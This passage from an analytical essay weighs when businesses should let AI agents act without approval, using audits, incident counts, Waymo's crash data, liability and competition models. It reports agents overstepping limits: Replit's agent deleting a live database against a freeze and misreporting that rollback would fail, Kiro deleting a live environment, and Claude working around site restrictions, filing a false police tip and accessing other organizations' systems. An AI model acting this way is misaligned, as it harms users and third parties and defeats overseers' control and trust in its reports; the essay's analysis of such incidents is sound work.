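Because the experiment also introduced repeat measurements and new pay, it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Pollution is also easier to audit than an AI agent, because a technician can measure smoke from the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, whereas two competent testers could disagree about whether an agent handled an ambiguous refund correctly. That probably makes the problem worse for AI agents, since an auditor who wants to please a client can more easily do so without stating anything false.

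Buyers could copy parts of the reform without waiting for a regulator. If 50 retailers use the same agent, each could contribute $2,000 to a $100,000 audit and have an outside body choose the auditor at random. Rerunning some of an auditor's tests costs even less. Suppose an auditor reports that an agent passed every test, but it actually fails 5% of them. A retailer that reran 50 randomly chosen tests would see at least one failure about 92% of the time. The retailer would need access to the tests, which vendors may refuse, partly for the good reason that published attacks help attackers.

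### What to ask of a certificate

Even an honest certificate may concern something other than what the retailer is about to use. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so, as Zeltser points out, the vendor decides what counts as one and which to submit. The retailer should therefore compare the scope of the audit with its own plans, line by line. A bad match might look like this:

| | What the audit covered | What the retailer plans to use |
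| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | The vendor's agent for answering customers' questions | The refund agent on the same platform |
| Tools | Order lookup | Order lookup and payments |
| Model | The version in use in January | A replacement that the vendor installed in April |
| Data | Invented orders | Real customer records and uploaded receipts |
| Date | Audit in January, last quarterly test in March | Launch in June |

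Even if every statement on this certificate is true, it is almost no evidence that the agent should be allowed to pay refunds. The missing payment tool matters most, because the tested agent could only look up orders and so had no way to make a wrong payment.

Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also suggests looking closely at the sections on safety and effects on society, where a vendor may be able to meet some requirements with documents alone. A retailer could ask, for example, whether anyone tested the rule that unusual claims go to a clerk, or whether the auditor only read it.

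If the vendor mentions insurance, the retailer should ask whose losses the policy covers. A policy that protects the vendor against lawsuits may pay the retailer nothing for a thousand small overpayments. Exclusions can narrow the coverage further.

The retailer should also ask how many tests the agent failed, how serious the failures were, and what the vendor changed afterwards. A vendor that can describe three failures and how it fixed them has given better evidence than one that repeats the number 5,000. If the answers are good, the retailer can focus its own testing on what the audit missed, mainly its returns policy and customers. It still has to measure the agent's error rate on ordinary refunds before comparing that rate with a 2% threshold.

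Finally, the retailer can write the certificate's scope into the contract. The vendor would have to give notice before it changes the model or adds a tool, and share the result of each quarterly test, including failures. A vendor may refuse for ordinary commercial reasons, but the retailer would then have to treat the certificate as describing the agent only as it was on the day of the last test.

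## What incident histories reveal

A certificate describes an agent as it was when somebody tested it. The retailer could also ask the vendor how often its refund agent has failed seriously at other companies. If the vendor truthfully answers ten times, the agent could be excellent or terrible.

### Ten incidents in how many tasks?

The incident rate is 1% if the ten incidents happened in 1,000 refunds, but 0.001% if they happened in a million. A retailer with 60 refunds a day handles about 21,900 a year, so it should expect about 219 incidents a year at the higher rate and about one every four and a half years at the lower rate. Ten is a small number, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice the observed one, but that uncertainty is tiny compared with the thousandfold difference between the two rates.

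Incident trends also mislead when they don't account for how much the agent is used. If incidents double while the number of refunds the agent handles quadruples, newspapers have twice as many incidents to report even though the agent's failure rate per refund has halved.

To inform a decision about autonomy, an incident history needs five things:

| What it needs | For the refund agent | What can happen without it |
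| --- | --- | --- |
| A definition of incident | Any refund wrong by more than $5, and any leak of customer data | One vendor counts every wrong refund while another counts only lawsuits |
| A count | All such incidents, at all of the vendor's customers | A few memorable stories take the place of a total |
| The amount of use | The number of refunds the agent decided in the same period | Ten in a thousand looks the same as ten in a million |
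| Severity | The money lost, and whether anyone recovered it | Ten $6 errors look as bad as ten leaked databases |
| Detection | Random audits as well as complaints | The vendor that never looks has the best record |

Detection is probably the hardest to get right. Suppose two vendors' agents each make 50 serious errors in 100,000 refunds. One vendor audits its agent and finds 40 of the errors, while the other relies on complaints and learns of five. The first vendor's record looks eight times as bad, so a buyer comparing the two records would reward the second vendor for not auditing.

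### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars come closest to having all five. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in American cities, analyzed the 271.3 million miles its cars drove without a human driver through June 2026. It found that they were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, which works out to about 183 crashes instead of 1,024. There were 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about three instead of 58.

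The analysis is Waymo's own, but outsiders can check much of it. Federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and it voluntarily publishes its mileage and the data behind the comparison. The analysis counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. Waymo's cars also carry sensors that record collisions, so few are likely to go unnoticed.

Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%, which is still large.

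*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, independently examined crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. It found 81% fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, very close to Waymo's own figure. For all crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68%. That reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, while Austin, where there was little data, had 4% more crashes.

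The institute could not do the same for Waymo's competitors. Those companies had about 70 crashes of this kind, but companies have to report only their crashes, not the miles they drive, so outsiders can't tell whether 70 is a lot.

Even Waymo's mileage is too small to answer some questions. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for an error-free pilot, a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, it would need 8.8 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles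 and about 400 years to drive 8.8 billion.

Waymo has nearly reached the threshold of 275 million miles, but that threshold assumes no deaths, and the company says it still has too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes. It can draw conclusions about injuries because they are about 70 times as common. An office agent's record is likely to have the same gap, with plenty of evidence about small errors and almost none about disasters.

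### The freeway suspension

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 on November 5. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, but the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

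No one could have predicted this from the 82% figure. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because its cars have driven too few freeway miles for a reliable result. Even if it had included freeways, the incident would not have counted, because a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything has not had an injury crash.

The near misses were a warning. After similar incidents in May, Waymo paused freeway rides, made corrections and gradually resumed service from late July, but its vehicles continued to enter construction zones. In *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, Paoletto (2026) quotes the DMV on these "recurring incursions".

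Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so old miles may not describe today's cars. In its analysis, Waymo responds that recent miles make up more of the total, and that splitting the data by version would leave too little in each part. It also says that it decides whether a new version is safe enough by using a safety case prepared before release, not the crash record.

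A retailer's average error rate could also hide a weak spot. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of ordinary refunds wrong but 30% of refunds on gift cards, which make up 2% of the total. Its overall error rate is 1.1%, below a 2% threshold. The retailer could have clerks decide gift-card refunds and leave the rest to the agent, much as California took Waymo off freeways but let it keep driving on surface streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week.

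### Replit's deleted database

Office and software agents have no record like Waymo's. Vendors rarely publish how many tasks their agents perform or how many go badly wrong, so the public history is mostly anecdotes. These are little help in estimating how often agents fail, but the detailed ones show how a failure happened.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose product writes software from plain-language descriptions. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. The agent then told him, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data.

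The agent had permission to change the live database, and the freeze was only an instruction in the chat. Lemkin disclosed the incident on X as it unfolded. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied there within days that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

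A single case is enough to show that an agent may ignore an instruction, so any deployer that relies on an instruction to protect live data can learn from this one. However, a failure rate can't be calculated from one customer's posts.

### The disputed role of Amazon's Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes to a live system the previous December, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. A tool that customers use to examine their AWS costs was then unavailable for 13 hours. The sources said that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that nobody else had to approve the change, although a second person's approval was normally required.

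Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through manual action. It said the interruption affected a single service in one of its two regions in mainland China, and that it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also said it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

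In both accounts, somebody had too much access, so a deployer that relies on containment would draw the same lesson from either. The disagreement matters much more for counting incidents. Amazon would count zero and the newspaper one if an incident is a failure that AI caused, but both would count one if it is any harmful event in which an agent took part. A vendor that uses the narrower definition can therefore truthfully report no incidents even if its agents took part in harmful events.

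The agent's choice also seems to have mattered. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but many would have hesitated to delete a live system to fix a problem in it. An agent's judgment affects how often it does the harmful things its access controls allow.

### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic searched its records for incidents and disclosed them in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), which sorts them into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages. Some of the websites belonged to U.S. federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified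 each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

One of the forms went to the Philadelphia police. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. On a police site about unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. The false tip ended up in spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later.

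The model was allowed to act on live websites that nobody had chosen for the purpose, and its own judgment was apparently the only safeguard against an invented task affecting a real murder case. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic afterwards cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic is also changing how it trains Claude, because most of the cases involved what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task.

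More serious incidents from the same year show how hard it is to count failures, even for a company that records what its agents do. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had accessed other organizations' systems. In one of them, 15 real systems installed a software package from the test, and Claude obtained and used a security company's credentials. According to Fortune (2026), none of the affected organizations had noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

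Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's earlier search missed a fourth incident, from January, which it found only in August while gathering transcripts to share with the evaluator METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

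Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. A deployer can't learn from either rate how likely Claude was to break into a real system when it had the chance. The wider search deliberately included many kinds of work besides cybersecurity tests, and a task in which failure was impossible shouldn't count as a success. A useful rate would divide the incidents by the number of cybersecurity tests that actually had a live connection.

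Anthropic also changed what its models can do during tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that detects unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. The software blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is better than finding the action in a transcript months later, but it covers only the kinds of failure Anthropic has thought to look for.

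### What incident databases collect

The public learned of these failures because a customer posted about one, insiders told a newspaper about another, and a company searched its own transcripts. Small overpayments would probably never become known in these ways.

Two public collections try to gather the known cases. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project launched in 2020, accepts reports from anyone, mostly news articles. Its editors look for alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system played a part, and group reports of the same event. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to find and classify news stories. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could have. The Philadelphia tip would probably be a hazard.

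A deployer can use both to find out how similar agents have failed. The retailer, for example, could search for incidents involving customer-service agents and turn each failure it finds into a test case for its own agent.

Neither collection can provide a failure rate, because neither records how much people used each system. If the number of entries doubles in a year, agents may have become worse, companies may have used them more, or reporters may have become more interested. News stories also tend to leave out the details that matter most for decisions about autonomy, such as what the agent had permission to do and whether somebody approved the action.

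Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, but the existing duties mostly concern severe harm or particular industries:

- **Driverless cars.** California has required companies that test them to report crashes since 2014, and the federal government has had a similar rule since 2021.
- **The most advanced models.** A California law known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days of discovery. The definition focuses on catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries.
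- **High-risk systems in the EU.** The AI Act requires vendors to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. This duty has little practical effect until the rest of the high-risk rules apply.
- **Personal data in the EU.** A company that learns of a data breach generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator, whether or not AI was involved.

If the refund agent leaked European customers' addresses, the retailer would probably have to report it, but none of these rules would require a report if the agent wrongly refused refunds to a thousand customers.

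### Whether other organizations react

There is some evidence that one organization's failure can change what another does. Anthropic reviewed its tests after OpenAI's disclosure. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Toyota and Nvidia paused their own tests on public roads. Toyota said it was concerned about the emotional effect on its test drivers, so its pause doesn't show that it now considered its cars more dangerous.

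The evidence is much weaker for companies that deploy office agents. The fall in VentureBeat's survey came just after Anthropic's disclosure of July 30, but Plumb reports no established cause. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. But this was the same person whose agent had worked around several refusals, and they had seen an agent ask to delete the C drive. Those experiences could explain the caution just as well.

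Vendors could use data they already have to study whether publicized failures make people less willing to let an agent act without approval. If they do, the use of auto-approve should fall in the weeks after a failure is publicized, especially among users of the product that failed. A drop that lasted only a few days would suggest that people were alarmed but had not changed their minds about the agent.

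### Overreaction and complacency

Psychologists have good reason to expect people to overreact to memorable incidents. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and a deleted database comes to mind more easily than ten thousand correct refunds. People may then choose a more dangerous but less memorable alternative. Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 additional Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because people drove instead of flying.

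A retailer could make a less tragic version of this mistake. Suppose its agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and its clerks get 3% wrong. If a manager reads about Replit and has the clerks handle all refunds again, the retailer would make about 438 more errors a year. At $50 per error, that would cost $21,900, on top of the clerks' wages.

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 space shuttle disaster, raises the opposite concern. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for any such damage. The shuttles came back safely, and engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. No one had to break the rules or hide evidence, because the group's idea of what was normal had changed.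 Then a seal failed during a launch in unusually cold weather, and all seven people on board died.

When only some failures cause harm, organizations can easily mistake luck for safety. Suppose one in 50 entries into a closed construction zone ends in a collision. A company would then have an 82% chance of seeing no collisions in ten entries. Ten harmless entries are therefore very little evidence of safety, but a manager who has seen them may well worry less about the eleventh. In experiments published in 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people rated managers whose projects had narrowly escaped disaster much closer to managers whose projects had succeeded than to those whose projects had failed.

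Complacency seems a greater danger than overreaction for most deployers. They see their own agent work without trouble every day and only occasionally read about someone else's disaster. Many of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed had already grown less careful. Overreaction also tends to be easier to correct, since a retailer that has gone back to clerks can measure the clerks' errors and change its mind. However, a company that has never let an agent do anything could easily be too cautious.

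A deployer can act on a vivid incident without assuming it shows how often such failures happen. After reading about Replit, the retailer should check whether its own agent can change live data that is protected only by an instruction. If so, that is a serious weakness, however rare such deletions are. Otherwise, the incident gives the retailer little reason to lower the agent's refund cap.

The retailer should also keep a record of near misses and decide in advance how many it will accept. If the agent sends $400 to the wrong customer and the customer returns it, the accounts show no loss, but the agent made the same mistake as if the customer had kept the money. The retailer might decide to require the clerk's approval again after three such payments in a month, even if it recovers every dollar.

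## Whether safety or competition sets the threshold

A retailer may plan to require the clerk's approval again after three misdirected payments, but that rule may be hard to keep if a rival starts advertising instant refunds. The agent would be no more reliable than before, but the retailer would now lose customers by requiring approval. People who agree about what a pilot or a certificate can show still disagree about what firms do in this position.

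One prediction is that organizations will set thresholds according to safety, because they lose customers, face lawsuits and pay higher insurance premiums when their agents fail. The opposing prediction is that competition will push thresholds below what safety warrants, because rivals gain whenever a careful firm waits and because outsiders bear much of the harm.

### Why thresholds might track safety

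A deployer that pays for roughly all the harm its agent does will keep requiring the clerk's approval as long as that costs less than the errors it prevents, even if the deployer doesn't care about safety for its own sake.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes when markets reward caution. Customers have to know how safe a product is, either before they buy it or from the harm it causes later, and act on what they know. The company needs accurate information about its own product and has to expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for long enough that a bad reputation would hurt it. Where these conditions fail, courts can make companies pay for harm and regulators can set minimum standards.

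Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet they don't generally compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make these companies pay for much of the harm their products do. They also cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better than pioneers, whose mistakes they can learn from. A retailer that waits a year may get a better refund agent for less money, and will know which false claims its rivals' agents accepted.

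Competition for staff may also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and rivals copy it. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but doubts how much recruits' stated reasons prove, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices even if those practices didn't decide their choice. Amodei also concedes that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

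### Why competition might loosen them

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, doubted that the conditions for safe markets would hold for AI. Customers can't easily judge a complex model, and even its developer may be overconfident about it. Many of the people an AI system harms never bought it. Competition makes speed more valuable, so each company has a reason to spend less on safety than it would without competitors. All of them might prefer that everyone be careful, but a company that is careful by itself falls behind.

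*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins the race, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

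Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × s × e/µ. But it wins one race in n, and when it does, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The two balance when:

s = µ / (e × n)

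If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ set to 1, it gives these results:

| Teams | How much each minds losing (e) | Safety level (s) | Chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

The race can become more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. For two teams with e = 1, this knowledge raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

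A disaster in this model is just as bad for the winner as for everyone else. Competition alone is enough to make the teams take risks, even though they can't push the harm onto outsiders. But the model assumes that the winner takes everything, which describes retailing poorly. A retailer that automates its refunds a year late loses some customers and keeps the rest. The model fits the AI labs better, though even there Askell and colleagues caution that a first-mover advantage may be weak or absent.

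### A threshold that includes rivals and outsiders

A simpler model suits most deployers. Suppose letting an agent act without approval saves $4 per task, and each failure costs the deployer $400. By the calculation that gave the retailer its 2% threshold, autonomy saves money if the agent fails on fewer than 1% of tasks ($4/$400).

Now suppose each failure also costs other people $1,600. For example, a customer might miss a rent payment because the agent wrongly froze their account. The total cost of a failure is then $2,000, and society breaks even at a failure rate of 0.2% ($4/$2,000). The deployer's limit is still 1%, because it doesn't pay the extra $1,600.

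Finally, suppose the deployer loses $2 a task in business to rivals while it keeps the human checkpoint. Autonomy is now worth $6 a task to the deployer, whose limit rises to 1.5%. Society's limit stays at 0.2%, because a rival gains the $2 the deployer loses.

| Whose limit | Gain per task | Cost per failure | Highest acceptable failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Society | $4 | $2,000 | 0.2% |
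| Deployer without rivals | $4 | $400 | 1% |
| Deployer with rivals | $6 | $400 | 1.5% |
| Deployer with rivals that also pays for outsiders' losses | $6 | $2,000 | 0.3% |

If an agent fails 1.2% of the time, a deployer without rivals would lose 80 cents a task by letting it act alone, but one with rivals would be $1.20 a task better off than if it waited. Society loses $20 a task in either case.

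With these numbers, competition affects the deployer's limit less than who pays for harm to outsiders. Removing competition would lower the limit only from 1.5% to 1%, while making the deployer pay for that harm would lower it to 0.3%, even with competition. If the agent harmed only its deployer, competition would matter more, because it would be the only reason for the limit to move.

### Uncertainty and other omissions

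Like the retailer's calculation, the model assumes a known failure rate, failures of equal size and a person who would have caught every one. Competition also changes how much a deployer is willing to pay to find out the rate. Suppose a deployer thinks its agent is equally likely to fail 0.2% or 1.6% of the time. The average is 0.9%, so without rivals the deployer could release the agent at once and expect to gain 40 cents a task. If it could first run a quick, perfect test and release the agent only if the rate was 0.2%, it would gain $1.60 a task on average, so the test is worth $1.20 a task.

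With $2 a task at stake, deploying even the bad agent costs the deployer only 40 cents a task more than waiting, and the same test is worth only 20 cents a task. So firms in a competitive market might state a reasonable threshold but gather little evidence on whether their agents meet it.

Firms also differ in how optimistic they are. Ten rivals might consider the same agent, which fails 1.2% of the time, and each might have a 10% chance of wrongly estimating the rate at below 1%. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one releases the agent. The others then start losing business, and the failure rate they will accept rises to 1.5%. The agent is now worth releasing, even though nearly all the firms had correctly rejected it.

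The model can also overstate how reckless deployers are, because it ignores benefits to outsiders. If failures hurt only the deployer and customers gained $1 a task from faster service, society's limit would be 1.25%, and a deployer without rivals would be too cautious at 1%. A manager who would be blamed for a visible failure but get no credit for an unnoticed saving might be even more cautious.

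### What would tell the two predictions apart

Growing use of agents is weak evidence for either prediction, because firms would use agents more anyway if the agents got better. A change in the threshold while the agent stays the same is much stronger evidence.

| What happens | If safety sets the threshold | If competition sets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rival automates, and the deployer's agent is no safer | The threshold stays put | The deployer accepts a higher failure rate |
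| The agent fails and the deployer pays | The deployer tightens | The deployer tightens, but less if rivals carry on |
| The agent fails and outsiders pay | The deployer tightens | Little changes |
| A rule would bind every rival | The deployer has no need of one | The deployer accepts a stricter limit than it would adopt alone |

The clearest test would compare firms' thresholds before and after a rival automates. Nobody appears to have published the data for this, and the available evidence is less direct.

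### Surveys of pressure and preparation

Deloitte, the consulting firm, surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries for its 2026 report on AI in companies. Only 21% said their organization had a mature governance model for AI agents. Deloitte's examples of mature governance include clear boundaries on which decisions need human approval, real-time monitoring and audit trails. 74% of respondents expected their companies to be using agents at least moderately by 2027, so at least 53% (74% minus 21%) expected such use but did not have mature governance when surveyed.

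That looks like an effect of competition, and the model predicts it for firms that gain little from evidence. But the survey compares current governance with future use, and some of these firms may build the controls before then. Moderate use can also mean an agent that drafts emails, for which an audit trail hardly matters. So the figures fit both predictions, though they count somewhat against the view that firms already have safety under control. Deloitte, which sells advice on governance, expects putting safety first to win commercially because retrofitting controls costs more.

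IBM asked about this pressure more directly in its 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, and 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. This is the best survey evidence for the competition prediction because the executives named the motive themselves. But buying an agent too early is different from giving it too much autonomy. Also, only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow" in adopting technology.

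Support for unreviewed production changes fell over the summer in VentureBeat's survey. If the fall is real, it suggests that safety sets the threshold, since competition was hardly easing at the time. Most teams told Pan and colleagues that they built agents for productivity gains, which fits both predictions because a firm wants the $4 saving whether or not it has rivals.

### Firms that pulled back

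Klarna, the Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, including refunds, returns and disputes. The company said this was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a human.

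This matches the safety prediction. Poor service annoyed the customers on whom Klarna's income depends, and the company changed course without a court or regulator forcing it to. But the correction took 15 months, and it was smaller than many headlines suggested. Klarna mostly just let customers reach a person again if they wanted to. It kept the assistant, which by November 2025 it estimated was doing the work of 853 full-time staff.

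Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The finance workers' union challenged the cuts at a workplace tribunal and said that call volumes were rising. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted that it had misjudged how many people it needed. The reversal was largely due to the union, and most organizations that deploy AI don't face a union that can contest a decision within weeks.

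Both cases involve failures that customers notice immediately, which is where the safety prediction is most likely to hold. They show that firms sometimes correct themselves, but not how often, because a company that quietly keeps a poor agent doesn't make the news.

### Whether courts make deployers pay

The most important number in the model is the share of the harm the deployer pays for. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made a deployer pay for what its chatbot had told a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

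Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The principle supports the safety prediction, since a deployer can't easily blame its agent, but the size of the award supports it much less. If one misled customer in 50 took a case like this to a tribunal, the airline would pay about C$16 in awards per failure, while each customer would lose around C$650. Lawyers and bad publicity add to the airline's cost, but newspapers will cover such cases less as they become common. The decision also doesn't bind other courts.

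The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes further for some kinds of harm. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. If technical complexity makes a defect too hard to prove, a court can presume the defect exists. Victims can claim for death, injury, damaged property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally.

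The directive mostly applies to the vendor. A retailer becomes liable as a manufacturer if it sells the software under its own name or substantially modifies it, but ordinarily not for just using a refund agent. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a customer wrongly refused a refund by the agent would have to rely on consumer or contract law. The directive will probably tighten thresholds for agents that can injure someone, mainly because vendors will put limits and warnings in their contracts, but it does little about the kind of error most office agents make.

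Amodei wants to keep existing liability law and add regulation because he thinks neither is enough alone. Mowshowitz agrees that liability isn't enough by itself, because the incentives are misaligned. The C$16 is a small example of the problem. The problem is worse in a catastrophe, because no company can pay damages greater than its assets.

### When insurers exclude AI

Insurance premiums could solve part of this problem by making deployers pay for risk before anything goes wrong. If an insurer charged $50,000 more a year to cover an agent without a spending cap, the deployer would have a reason to install one. This works only if insurers offer the cover and can tell safe agents from dangerous ones.

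Some insurers, however, are moving to exclude AI risks. Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Two months earlier, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusion.

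An exclusion gives a deployer with plenty of money more reason to be careful, because it would have to pay for failures itself. It can make a small deployer less careful. Suppose a firm worth $1 million has an agent that does $10 million of damage once in a million tasks. The expected damage is $10 a task, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 a task. If autonomy saves $4 a task, the firm goes ahead, and the victims bear most of the loss. Askell and colleagues similarly argued that AI developers may give too little weight to disasters that would cost more than they can pay.

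The exclusions also suggest that insurers don't yet trust the available evidence about agents, because if they could price the risk, they could charge more for it instead of excluding it. The exclusions don't show that agents are dangerous. Wherever one applies, though, the safety prediction loses one of its three mechanisms. Specialist cover, such as the policies that AIUC arranges, could restore that mechanism.

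### OpenAI's pauses

The AI labs use their own agents for research, so each is both vendor and deployer. They compete more directly than retailers do, and they have announced several of their decisions to stop or slow down.

OpenAI's pause in September is fairly good evidence for the safety prediction. In an explanation quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said its safety case had assumed that a model in training couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. On September 20, an agent reached it. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with their use of tools. It resumed on October 1, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). A firm that cared only about speed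 would have fixed the faulty run and kept the others going. OpenAI also tightened its limits when it restarted by moving training offline.

Outside pressure may have contributed to the pause. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI decided to halt development hours after disclosing, on September 25, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. On that timing, the wider pause lasted about six days. Lawmakers were already pressing the labs to slow down. This pressure is consistent with the safety prediction that firms become careful when failures hurt them, but it suggests that the same failure, if kept private, might have led to a shorter pause or none.

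It was also OpenAI's second halt in three months. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gave two reasons for the earlier slowdown: an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. By September 11, 24 days later, OpenAI had launched Astra. The company may have finished the safeguards in that time, or it may have felt that it couldn't wait longer, so this episode fits both predictions.

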